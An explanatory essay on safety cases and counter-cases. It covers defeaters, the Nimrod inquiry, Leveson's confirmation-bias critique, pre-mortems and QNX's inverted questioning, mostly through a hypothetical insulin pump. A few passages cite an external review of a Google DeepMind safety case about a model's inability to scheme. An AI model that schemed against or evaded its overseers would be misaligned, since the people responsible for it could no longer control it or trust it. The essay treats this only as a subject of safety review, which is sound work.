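# Counter-cases: building and judging the argument that a system is unsafe

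## Safety cases, and why someone should argue the opposite

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A counter-case is a structured argument against that conclusion or a claim it depends on, written so that whoever decides about the system hears both sides. Safety cases have a long history in engineering, but counter-cases are recent and came out of a dispute over what goes wrong when everyone who writes an argument is arguing for approval.

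Safety cases developed after a series of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). In Britain, a new defence, nuclear or rail system now needs a safety case before it can be approved (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*, 2021). Under prescriptive regulation, a company shows that it has followed the rules, but a company that must submit a safety case chooses its own argument that its system is safe and has to persuade a regulator that the argument holds.

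### The parts of a safety case

Hawkins works through a simplified case for an infusion pump, a device that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The case's top claim, the conclusion it aims to establish, is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A design document specifies which pump the claim covers, and the user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the developers have reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, a common test in British safety regulation.

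Nobody can check a claim that broad directly, so the developers divide it. Their hazard log, a running list of the ways the pump could hurt someone, has three entries: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. For each hazard, the developers make a sub-claim that they have reduced it far enough. The reasoning that joins the sub-claims to the top claim is an argument step. In this case, the reasoning is that these are the hazards and each one is under control, so the pump is adequately safe. The developers keep dividing until they reach claims that a single piece of evidence can support. For low blood sugar, that evidence might be a test report showing that the pump never delivered more insulin than the prescribed dose.

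The argument step works only if the log is complete. In *Assurance 2.0*, a manifesto for stricter assurance methods, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask developers to state such conditions as separate claims and find evidence for them. Most steps in current safety cases are inductive, meaning that the sub-claims make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want deductive steps wherever possible, in which the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. Once the pump's developers have to state that the log lists every credible hazard, a critic knows which claim to challenge.

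### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The pump illustrates all three.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. Suppose the developers claim that their log is complete, but it has no entry for allergy. Experience with earlier infusion pumps shows that some patients have allergic reactions to the materials, so the claim is wrong.

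An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unsound. For example, the measurements in the dose report may have come from a faulty flow meter. Hawkins raises a similar worry about the design document, which may be out of date and describe a pump the factory no longer makes.

With an undercutting defeater, the evidence may be good, but it does not support the claim. Suppose the flow meter worked and every reading in the report is true, but the engineers tested the pump with last year's software. The readings are evidence of how the pump behaved with that software, but they don't establish how it behaves with the current version. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which engineers have a method for judging test results but validated it against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, and nobody knows more about how the changes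 matter, Bloomfield and Rushby count that validation as worthless for the new version.

Authors use these terms differently. Hawkins defines only rebuttal and undercutting, and Bloomfield and Rushby extend undercutting to cover evidence that is merely insufficient. A separate word for undermining is still useful because the repairs differ. A team with a faulty flow meter can repeat the same test, while a team with the wrong software version needs a different test or a narrower claim. The more important difference is that rebutting a claim gives a reason to believe the opposite, while undermining or undercutting it removes its support and leaves its truth undecided.

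Defeaters can themselves be defeated. The developers in Hawkins's example consider whether users might modify the pump, and answer with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. They have no answer to the defeater about allergy, so they add it to the log and write a fourth sub-claim.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw it explode at about 3,000 feet. All fourteen people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, explained in a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

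BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, which takes its figures from the same inquiry. Haddon-Cave's second speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), adds that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated when the project team signed off the case during a PowerPoint session. Nobody at the base that flew and maintained the aircraft had helped to write the case.

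Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for thirty years. In the terms above, that record was open to an undercutting defeater, because thirty years without a catastrophic fire is about what one would expect from either a safe aircraft or one with a fault that rarely causes such a fire. There was also evidence of danger, since the fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and the pipes in question ran at 400 degrees. Someone whose job was to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous could have made these points, though nobody can know whether the Ministry would have listened.

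Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general had become self-fulfilling prophecies, in which the writers argued that a platform was safe without examining why it might not be. He wanted to rename them "risk cases". He did not want to abolish safety cases, and in the 2017 speech he called them invaluable when properly used.

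### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, drew a harsher conclusion. She had been an expert consultant to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases for American offshore drilling. Her paper against the idea, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), set off a long argument among safety engineers.

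Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and read evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants to show. In her lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that someone can always construct an argument that a system is safe, and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. She adds that people whose goal is to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence that supports it. A persuasive safety case is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe, since its writers would probably have produced one either way. Leveson also states that the Nimrod inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. This goes further than Haddon-Cave did, since he listed the safety case as one of seven steps to the loss, beginning with design flaws in the 1960s.

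Leveson (2014) argued in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that outside review does not fix the method because reviewers have the same bias as the people whose work they read. Andrew Rae of York restated her point as a complaint that regulators slip into the applicant's mindset when they should be playing the adversary. Peter Ladkin (2014) quoted Rae's summary and asked why the engineers who approve civil aviation designs do not suffer badly from the same bias.

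An evaluator should therefore set out to show that the system is unsafe. Leveson's slides describe analysts who had no brief to promote a new American missile defence system and looked for ways it might launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component was working as intended. However, this is Leveson's account of her own hazard-analysis method, and it does not show how much of the result came from the method rather than from setting out to find dangers.

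She wanted regulators to prescribe procedures and stop certifying systems on the basis of arguments, so her preferred remedy also differed from a counter-case. She reasoned that an engineer who must follow a set process has no chance to pick out the flattering evidence. Rae replied in the thread that somebody still has to judge whether the prescribed process suits the system.

Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated North Sea platforms and then helped to design Australia's offshore safety authority, reviewed Leveson's paper at length in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepted the point about confirmation bias and said that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for that reason. He thought that she had left out the regulator's role and relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he regarded as a badly flawed use of the method. He also found no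 support for her statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had suffered much higher accident rates.

The reply works where the regulator is strong. Leveson's figures from the 2014 thread suggest how many staff that takes: Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while two American agencies had about 60 inspectors between them for 3,500. Even a well-staffed regulator answers her objection only if its reviewers actually look for flaws in the safety case.

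Habli and colleagues rejected some of the criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after development is over. They called the concern about confirmation bias credible and worth considering. They also conceded much more than Wilkinson had, writing that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor and consists largely of interviews, literature reviews and detailed anecdotes. They noted that the same is true of most safety activities, and recommended comparing safety cases with rival approaches in particular settings.

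Hawkins's 2025 method is a practical answer from the same university. Developers must stop at each level of the argument, list the significant challenges to it and deal with them before going further. He argues that leaving all criticism to a reviewer at the end encourages developers to think only about the positive side. The method is sensible and takes little extra effort, but until the independent review, the people looking for objections are those with the most reason not to find any. The pump example illustrates the method but does not test it. In *Measurement + Control*, another thread on the mailing list, Rae (2013) argued that only an outsider with a somewhat adversarial mindset can tell an organisation whether it is managing safety well or merely thinks it is.

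### What a counter-case adds

Bloomfield and Rushby's "countercase" could give that outsider a defined task. They define it as an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. (A safety case is one type of assurance case; others may concern security or reliability, for example.) They suggest that a different team could write the countercase, since people with another viewpoint may raise defeaters that the original team would not expect.

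A counter-case written before the infusion pump's developers noticed the allergy problem would have the top claim that the pump is not adequately safe for routine use. One sub-claim is that some patients will react to the pump's materials in routine use, and another is that the developers have done nothing to reduce that risk. The evidence is incident reports from earlier pumps, the new pump's list of materials, and the hazard log, which has no entry for allergic reactions. The argument step uses the safety case's own definition of adequate safety, which requires every hazard to be reduced as low as reasonably practicable, so one neglected hazard is enough to show that the pump is not adequately safe.

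That last point gives the counter-case an advantage. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a single strong defeater would be enough, and compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs only one vulnerability and the defender has to cover them all. The comparison holds best for rebutting defeaters. A team that shows only that the dose tests used the wrong software has shown that nobody knows whether the pump is safe, but has not yet shown that the top claim is false. Whether that is enough to stop the pump depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if neither establishes its claim.

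A list of objections is easier to produce than a counter-case, and easier to dismiss. The critic doesn't have to say which objections matter, how they combine or what would settle them, and the developer can answer twenty small ones while leaving the serious one unanswered. In a counter-case, the critic commits to a conclusion and the steps that lead to it, so the developer can attack that argument just as the critic attacks the safety case. For example, if the new pump contains a different plastic from the old ones, the incident reports no longer support the claim about allergy, and the counter-case fails at that step.

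An ordinary reviewer judges whether the safety case holds up, usually starting from the case's own structure and evidence, and can legitimately finish with nothing to report. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent external reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that they tend to be involved only periodically and mostly towards the end. A counter-case team must make the strongest argument it can that the system is unsafe, and may use evidence that the safety case never mentions.

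Red-teaming attacks the system itself, for example by trying to break into the pump's software or trick it into delivering an overdose. A counter-case challenges the argument for using the pump. A successful attack would be excellent evidence for a counter-case. A failed one would normally go into the safety case, where the opposing team could still object that the attackers had two days and no access to the source code. Many defeaters can be found without an attack, such as when a reviewer reads a design document and sees that it is out of date.

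Bloomfield and Rushby described the countercase in two paragraphs, without a worked example, and listed its usefulness among the things to evaluate as engineers apply their framework. Rae had already proposed experiments in the 2014 thread to find out whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses, and how far one can prime a reviewer to believe that a system is probably safe.

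## Choosing what the counter-case sets out to prove

Bloomfield and Rushby define a counter-case as aimed at the top claim, but the opposing team, which builds the counter-case, can also try to prove something stronger or weaker. In argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a counter-case as an attempt to refute whichever claim is under consideration, not necessarily the top one. A stronger conclusion usually requires evidence that the team may be unable to get. A weaker one is easier to prove, but decision-makers can easily read too much into it.

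### Four possible conclusions

Roughly from strongest to weakest, an opposing team can argue that the system will cause harm, that its risk exceeds the agreed limit, that a claim the safety case depends on is false, or that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The pump's allergy problem can illustrate all four. Suppose the regulator wants every hazard to be as low as reasonably practicable and also sets a ceiling of one serious allergic reaction a year for every 10,000 patients. (This number, like the others for the pump, is hypothetical.)

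To argue that the pump will cause allergic reactions, the team needs a known cause and enough exposure to make harm close to certain. If the pump's adhesive gives one patient in 20,000 a serious reaction each year, and 200,000 patients will wear the pump, about ten will have a serious reaction each year. A decision-maker can then conclude that patients will be hurt, and plan for it. But the pump still meets the regulator's test if no reasonable precaution would lower the rate, because one in 20,000 is half the ceiling. Proof of harm defeats the top claim only when the safety case rules out harm of that kind or frequency.

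Usually nobody can prove in advance that a rare disaster will happen, and the best evidence is harm that has already occurred. Squair (2014) gave the example of Boeing's lithium batteries in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list. Boeing tested the batteries under the American aviation regulator's guidance and received certification. Airlines then had battery fires in service that were worse than expected, and nobody had fully anticipated their causes.

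To argue that the risk exceeds the limit, the team needs an agreed limit, an estimate of the risk, and a reason to think that the estimate applies to this system. Suppose hospitals recorded 30 serious reactions over 100,000 patient-years with an older pump. That is three a year for every 10,000 patients, and even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be below two. If the new pump holds the same adhesive against the skin for as long, it exceeds the limit. The team can also use the other half of the regulator's test, which doesn't require a rate, by showing that a safer adhesive was available at a similar price and the developers did not use it. Either way, the decision-maker may infer that the top claim is false for the pump as designed, though a new adhesive might make it true.

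One counterexample may be enough to prove that a claim in the safety case is false, as it was for the claim that the original hazard log was complete. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 this way in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The case they reviewed relied on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, but in the outage a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

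If the team succeeds, the decision-maker may infer that the argument fails as written, but not that the pump is unsafe. The safety case has the form "if the log is complete and every hazard in it is under control, then the pump is adequately safe". If the log is incomplete, that statement no longer shows whether the pump is safe. The designers might, for example, have chosen a hypoallergenic adhesive for some other reason. By contrast, a hazard that the developers could reasonably have reduced further defeats the top claim by definition. Before attacking a claim, the opposing team should therefore work out whether the top claim could still be true if that claim were false.

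The team does not need evidence of harm to argue that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. Suppose the developers rely on a trial in which 1,000 patients wore the pump for a year and none had a serious reaction. If the pump caused serious reactions at ten times the permitted rate, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none in that trial. The team can therefore argue from the trial report alone that the trial cannot establish that the pump stays within the permitted rate.

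*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top claim. The developers have to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument to overcome it, or examine it and knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. The decision-maker can infer that nobody has yet shown the pump to be safe, but not how many patients will react. Barrett and colleagues aimed at this level in their own counter-cases against Google DeepMind's safety case. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it did before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when worried engineers could not prove that the seals would fail.

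### From a flawed argument to an unsafe system

In the thread where Squair described the batteries, Ladkin (2014) argued that demolishing a safety case does not prove the system is dangerous. He described an assessor who receives hundreds of pages of mixed considerations, does not understand half of them, and reads at the end that the system is acceptably safe. Accepting such an argument is close to an act of faith, he wrote, especially as people who criticise arguments are almost always right. But some of the systems turn out to be acceptably safe anyway, so the inference from "this argument is full of holes" to "this system is not acceptably safe" is "often wrong".

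A persuasive critique is weak evidence of danger if the critic would have produced one whether or not the system was safe. Leveson makes the corresponding objection to safety cases. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in ten systems is unsafe, and that a competent critic finds a serious flaw in 99% of the safety cases for unsafe systems and 95% of those for safe ones. Finding a flaw then raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to only 10.4%. Now suppose the critic looks for documented injuries from similar equipment, and finds them for 40% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones. Finding such injuries raises the probability from 10% to 69%.

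None of the replies to Ladkin in the thread defended the inference. Leveson (2014) disputed his definition of confirmation bias, which she said was much narrower than the one psychologists use. Jones (2014) argued that a belief can be biased even if it turns out to be true. He used the story of the turkeys who conclude from daily feeding that the farmer means them well, and said that all of them suffer from confirmation bias, including the one that is pardoned. Ladkin replied that if the farmer likes the turkeys and lets them all grow old, they have made a successful induction.

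They did not settle what counts as bias. But Jones's example supports Ladkin on what can be inferred about a system from a bad argument, because the pardoned turkey has the same poor argument as the others and is safe. Ladkin gave no figures for how often the inference fails, so "often" is one experienced assessor's judgement.

Sometimes a decision-maker can learn more from a hole in the safety argument. If the pump's developers could rerun their dose tests on the current software in an afternoon, but refuse to when someone points out the error, their refusal is a reason for suspicion. A hole can also defeat the top claim if safety is defined in terms of what has been shown. Hawkins's definition for the pump requires that "all hazards are shown to be reduced" far enough, so, taken literally, the top claim is false if the demonstration fails. A regulator could then refuse approval because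 of the software error alone, but would have no grounds for telling patients that the pump is dangerous.

### Mirroring the safety case or starting afresh

An opposing team also has to choose a structure for its argument. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a simple way to start from an existing safety case. The team attacks the safety case's claims and argues, as its own claims, the doubts that the developers have answered. The mirrored counter-case below applies this approach to the pump.

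| In the pump's safety case | In the mirrored counter-case | Where the opposing team might look |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the hazard log is complete | The log omits a credible hazard | Incident reports for other pumps |
| Answered doubt: users might modify the pump, but tests before release found it tamper-proof | Some users can modify it | Worn pumps that patients have sent in for repair |
| Answered doubt: the design document might not match the pump, but qualified engineers wrote and reviewed it | The factory makes a different pump | A pump from the production line, taken apart and compared with the document |
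| Answered doubt: patients might ignore the user's guide, but training and audits will prevent this | Many patients will use the pump in other ways | Patients using similar pumps at home |

The doubt about the user's guide is a promising focus for the counter-case. Hawkins notes that some of the evidence for the developers' answer, including training records and audit reports, will not exist until the pump is in use, so the developers can offer only a plan in its place when the regulator decides.

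Mirroring makes the two arguments easy to compare, since each objection is attached to a particular claim. But the opposing team tends to focus on hazards the developers have already considered. A team that starts afresh, without the safety case, would ask how someone wearing the pump could end up in hospital. It might discover that pharmacies stock insulin in two strengths and that both cartridges fit, so a pump that delivers the right volume can still give a patient twice the intended dose. A team working through the developers' dose tests could easily miss this, because the tests themselves are sound.

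Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a totally independent counter-case may also raise irrelevant defeaters. For instance, the team might prove that the pump is dangerous when someone fills it with a different drug. If the user's guide forbids that, the finding does not refute the top claim about routine use. The objection is relevant only if the team can show that patients will do it in practice and that the safety case should therefore have covered it.

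It makes sense for the opposing team to look for hazards independently before working from the safety case's claims. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause severe harm and then compare their results with the developer's, partly so that the developer's account does not shape what they look for. The opposing team can then match each finding to a claim in the safety case. If a finding matches no claim, the team should keep it only if it would change the decision if true. The cartridge problem would pass this test as a hazard missing from the safety case.

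Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest arguing several different but related top claims instead of the bare negation, such as claims about different risks, freedom from critical defects, and operation in a different environment. For the pump, a team might try to show that the dosing software has no fault that could double a dose, that serious allergic reactions stay below the ceiling, and that the pump is adequately safe for children at home as well as for adults in hospital. Each of these claims calls for particular evidence, so the team has a better idea where to begin than it would with "not adequately safe". The results can also be more useful. If the team can support the claim about adults in hospital but not the one about children at home, the regulator can approve the pump for hospitals.

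The drawback is that the team is again trying to establish favourable claims, which brings back the bias a counter-case is supposed to counteract. One safeguard would be for the team to argue against each of the related claims instead.

### A separate counter-case or one self-critical case

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) observes that the traditional assurance case uses a positive argument, which is why an organisation might need a second document to argue the opposite. In principle, one document could reach either conclusion, because slides by the consultancy NCC Group (2024) define an assurance case as an argument that a system is adequately dependable "(or not)".

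The method that Hawkins developed at York is an attempt to make a single case more self-critical. It has six stages:

1. The developers draft one level of the argument, as a proposal and not as something they assume to be true.
2. They look for significant challenges to that level, including ones for which nobody has evidence yet.
3. They choose a response to each challenge.
4. They carry out the responses, then return to the first stage for the next level down.
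5. People who did not help to develop the case review it. They can do this at any milestone and need not wait for the finished version.
6. The developers and operators watch for new evidence against the case and update it for as long as the system is in use.

The developers can respond to a challenge in five ways. They can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons for trusting the challenged document or evidence, make the operators responsible for keeping an assumption true, or monitor the system for signs of trouble. They can also combine these responses. When the pump's developers consider that their hazard log may be incomplete, they defend the process that produced it and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

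The main advantage of this method is that problems can be found early. Changing an adhesive costs little while the pump is still being designed, but if the counter-case arrives just before approval, the factory may already have bought a year's supply. The developers also know the pump better than any outsider.

A single case can end with the finding that a system is unsafe. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, told the mailing list about one for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry into the Waterfall rail accident in Australia had recommended the device, and White set out to argue that it made the train safer. The evidence indicated instead that the device increased the overall risk, and that removing or disabling it would make the train safer. White concluded that an author can claim only what the evidence supports, and that ignoring unfavourable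 evidence is dishonest under any system of regulation. The example is encouraging, but it is one author's account, and the comparison of risks seems to have been clear. When the evidence is ambiguous, an honest author who expects a system to be safe can still interpret it too favourably.

The York method lets the developers decide which challenges are significant enough to record and when they have answered one. Hawkins wants them to keep a record of the challenges and answers, and suggests leaving it out of the main view of the argument so that it does not distract the reader. This makes a long case easier to follow, but a busy regulator will normally see only the favourable argument and will have to ask for the objections. A separate counter-case also shows the regulator the objections, made by people who have not already decided that the answers are good enough.

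The two approaches work well together. Developers can use the York method throughout design, and an opposing team can build a counter-case before the few decisions where a mistake would be very serious. That team can look through the record of answered challenges for doubts to reopen.

### A scoping checklist

If the two sides mean different things by "the system" or by "harm", they can both be right, and the adjudicator, the person or body that decides between them, will learn very little. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly and recommend that reviewers get explicit definitions from the developer. An opposing team should settle these five points in writing before it starts:

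- System boundary: does the claim cover only the pump, or also the cartridges, the software updates and the staff who train patients? For an AI system, the same point arises over whether the claim covers only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- Environment: who will use the system, where, and under whose supervision? Google DeepMind's case was about "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether that meant the AI laboratory or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
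- Severity of harm: which injuries or losses count, and how many are too many? If the developer gives no threshold, the team should choose one and explain it. Barrett and colleagues drew on American and British thresholds and counted as severe a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.
- Time period: how long is the claim supposed to hold, and what would end it sooner? A new adhesive supplier or software version could invalidate the pump's evidence overnight. With AI the developer may be working to make the evidence obsolete, since some of the abilities whose absence makes a model safe, such as awareness of its own situation, also make it more useful.
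- Decision at stake: what will someone do differently if the counter-case succeeds? Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they listed fourteen purposes it might have had.

The decision should also determine which conclusion the team tries to prove. If the regulator is deciding whether to approve a new pump and the developers have to demonstrate its safety, the team may only need to show that the developers' trial was too small. If 50,000 patients already depend on the pump, a recall could leave some without insulin, so the regulator would need evidence that leaving the pump in use is riskier than recalling it.

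## Finding possible failures: pre-mortems and inverted questions

Once an opposing team has settled its scope, it needs a list of possible failures to argue from. Records of past incidents are the easiest place to start. Farsight, one of several software tools covered in *RiskLens* (2026), compares an AI designer's prompt with a collection of incident reports and retrieves the closest matches. For the insulin pump, a similar search would find the allergic reactions to earlier pumps, but not a failure that nobody has reported yet.

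Somebody has to imagine how a system could fail. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that people and AI systems write structured stories about how frontier AI could fail and what harm would follow, on the grounds that researchers had to describe adverse events such as toxicity before they could measure them. The paper acknowledges that organised methods for doing this with AI barely exist. Project managers and software engineers have older methods that an opposing team can borrow.

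### Klein's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise because people who have doubts about a plan are often reluctant to voice them while their colleagues are still enthusiastic. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
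2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For the next few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally think it impolite to mention.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others reads out a different one, and they continue until the team has recorded them all.
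5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

*The Pre-Mortem*, a training handout based on a book Klein published in 2003, describes the exercise as taking about an hour, including three minutes of writing. The team deals with the two or three most worrying items straight away, holds another meeting about the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months.

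The wording of the second step matters because, according to the handout, people who are asked what might go wrong still tend to assume that the plan will work, which limits what they think of. If the leader tells them that the plan did fail, they only have to explain why. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing to give military planners some advanced algorithms for air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would not easily fit on the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run. The algorithm's developers then revealed that they had already built a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

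Klein designed the exercise for people who want their plan to succeed, so an opposing team has to adapt it. The imagined failure should contradict the safety case's top claim. For the pump, the leader might announce that a year has passed since approval and that a patient has died while using the pump exactly as the user's guide describes. The last step also changes. The opposing team uses the list to look for evidence and leaves the repairs to the developers. It helps to include people who know the system well, since in Klein's example both the problem and its solution came from people already on the project.

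### Does a pre-mortem find more failures?

Klein supports the method with an often-repeated figure from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that they found that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. But Jason Collins, who summarises the research in *The premortem*, writes that the study measured how many reasons people gave. People gave about 30% more when they imagined that the event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the figure cannot show that people were better at identifying the correct ones.

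A longer list is still useful to a team that intends to check each item. A team that would have thought of 20 possible failures might now think of 26. But the extra six could all be worthless, and checking them takes time.

Later experiments mostly measured confidence. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared five conditions using 178 university students and a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 influenza outbreak. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence recovered most among those who had done the pre-mortem. A team building a counter-case may therefore lose its doubts if it discusses fixes in the same session, before anyone has checked whether the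 fixes work.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered an email telling them to change their passwords within five days of a possible security breach. The pre-mortem reduced their confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in groups made no significant difference, though an experiment that small could easily miss a real one. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither result shows that the students found the plans' real weaknesses.

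A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff is more relevant because it assessed the risks that people found. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results blind. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding rare and potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. Finding such risks is close to what an opposing team has to do. However, 101 people make only about twenty teams of that size, and all of them worked on the same scenario.

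The exercise may also affect which explanations people favour. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three pre-registered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less overconfident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so engineering teams might behave differently. If they don't, the pump's developers would come up with more stories about careless patients in a pre-mortem than about mistakes in their own software. An opposing team has less reason to protect the developers, so it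 should hold its own session.

It would be sensible to hold two sessions with different people, because when a method is unreliable, the list of possible failures depends heavily on who took part. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that earlier work had found low reliability in some of the methods hospitals use to predict hazards.

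### The inverted question at BlackBerry QNX

Engineers at BlackBerry QNX tried a different approach on a real product, an operating system for cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices. The company prepared safety cases for it in 2010, 2012, 2013, 2014, 2015 and 2016, and auditors accepted them all. At the level QNX was certified to, one of the standards involved requires less than one failure in ten million hours of operation.

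Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, explains what changed for the 2018 certification. Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the company, shared Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. QNX therefore asked the engineer preparing the case to argue that the operating system was unsafe, record every doubt, and then try to eliminate the doubts one by one. (The method is now called eliminative argumentation.)

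*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported an experiment on whether the notation engineers use for a safety argument influences the argument's structure. The usual notation at QNX was Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims and evidence as boxes joined by arrows. In the 2019 paper, Hobbs cites the experiment as "some evidence" that using this notation leads to confirmation bias. The notation is one of several things that could make an author favour the safe conclusion.

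He demonstrates the bias with a number puzzle, which he explained on the engineering podcast Embedded (*Paint the Iceberg Yellow*). He shows people the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to work out the rule by suggesting further numbers. They suggest 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. The actual rule is only that each number must be larger than the one before. Some groups continue into the forties before somebody suggests 137 to be awkward and learns that it fits too. They could not have discovered their mistake by suggesting only even numbers.

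QNX's engineers had been asking about their processes in much the same way. One process required programmers to publish static analysis results with any code change they submitted for review. Static analysis tools check code for likely errors without running it. While preparing the earlier safety cases, the engineers always asked whether programmers were following this process. The programmers said yes, and an audit of some randomly chosen reviews supported their answer.

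For the 2018 case, the engineers inverted the question and asked programmers whether they could remember anyone skipping the process. Some could. They always published results when they first submitted a change, but if a reviewer asked for corrections, they did not always publish new results with the corrected version. This had worried them for some time, but it wasn't serious enough to report as a safety problem, and they had no other way to raise it.

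Both answers were honest. Someone who follows the process nearly all the time can reasonably say "Yes, we follow the process", but a single exception is enough to answer the inverted question. Small audits can also miss rare exceptions. If one review in twenty lacked an up-to-date result, an audit of twenty random reviews would still have about a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The engineers treated their evidence with the same suspicion. QNX regularly sends customers a document listing bugs that could affect safety, and the engineers supposed that it was incomplete, inaccurate or late. They could not rule out that it was late, and when they investigated, they found that the company had not always kept to its schedule. They also questioned the tests in which QNX introduces faults into the core of the operating system to see how it copes. The artificial faults were not truly representative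 of random errors in the field, so the company began to make them more realistic.

The 2018 case revealed more than twenty problems that the previous cases had missed, some in the company's procedures and some in the product's design and implementation. QNX fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others needed changes that would take time, so QNX submitted thirteen concession requests to TÜV Rheinland, the certification body. In a concession request, the company admits that it has not fully complied with part of a standard and sets out a plan to correct this. Most of the doubts that engineers raised did not reveal a problem, as one would expect when people are encouraged to raise as many as possible.

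The findings are impressive for a product that had been through six safety cases, but QNX did not have a second team prepare the 2018 case in the old way for comparison, so the new method may not account for all of them. Its novelty could have made everyone more attentive, and some of the problems could have arisen since 2016. Hobbs says ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes, although they had not. He also worked on the product and reports no independent count of the problems. A company could easily test the inverted question by asking half its programmers, chosen at random, the old question and the other half the new one.

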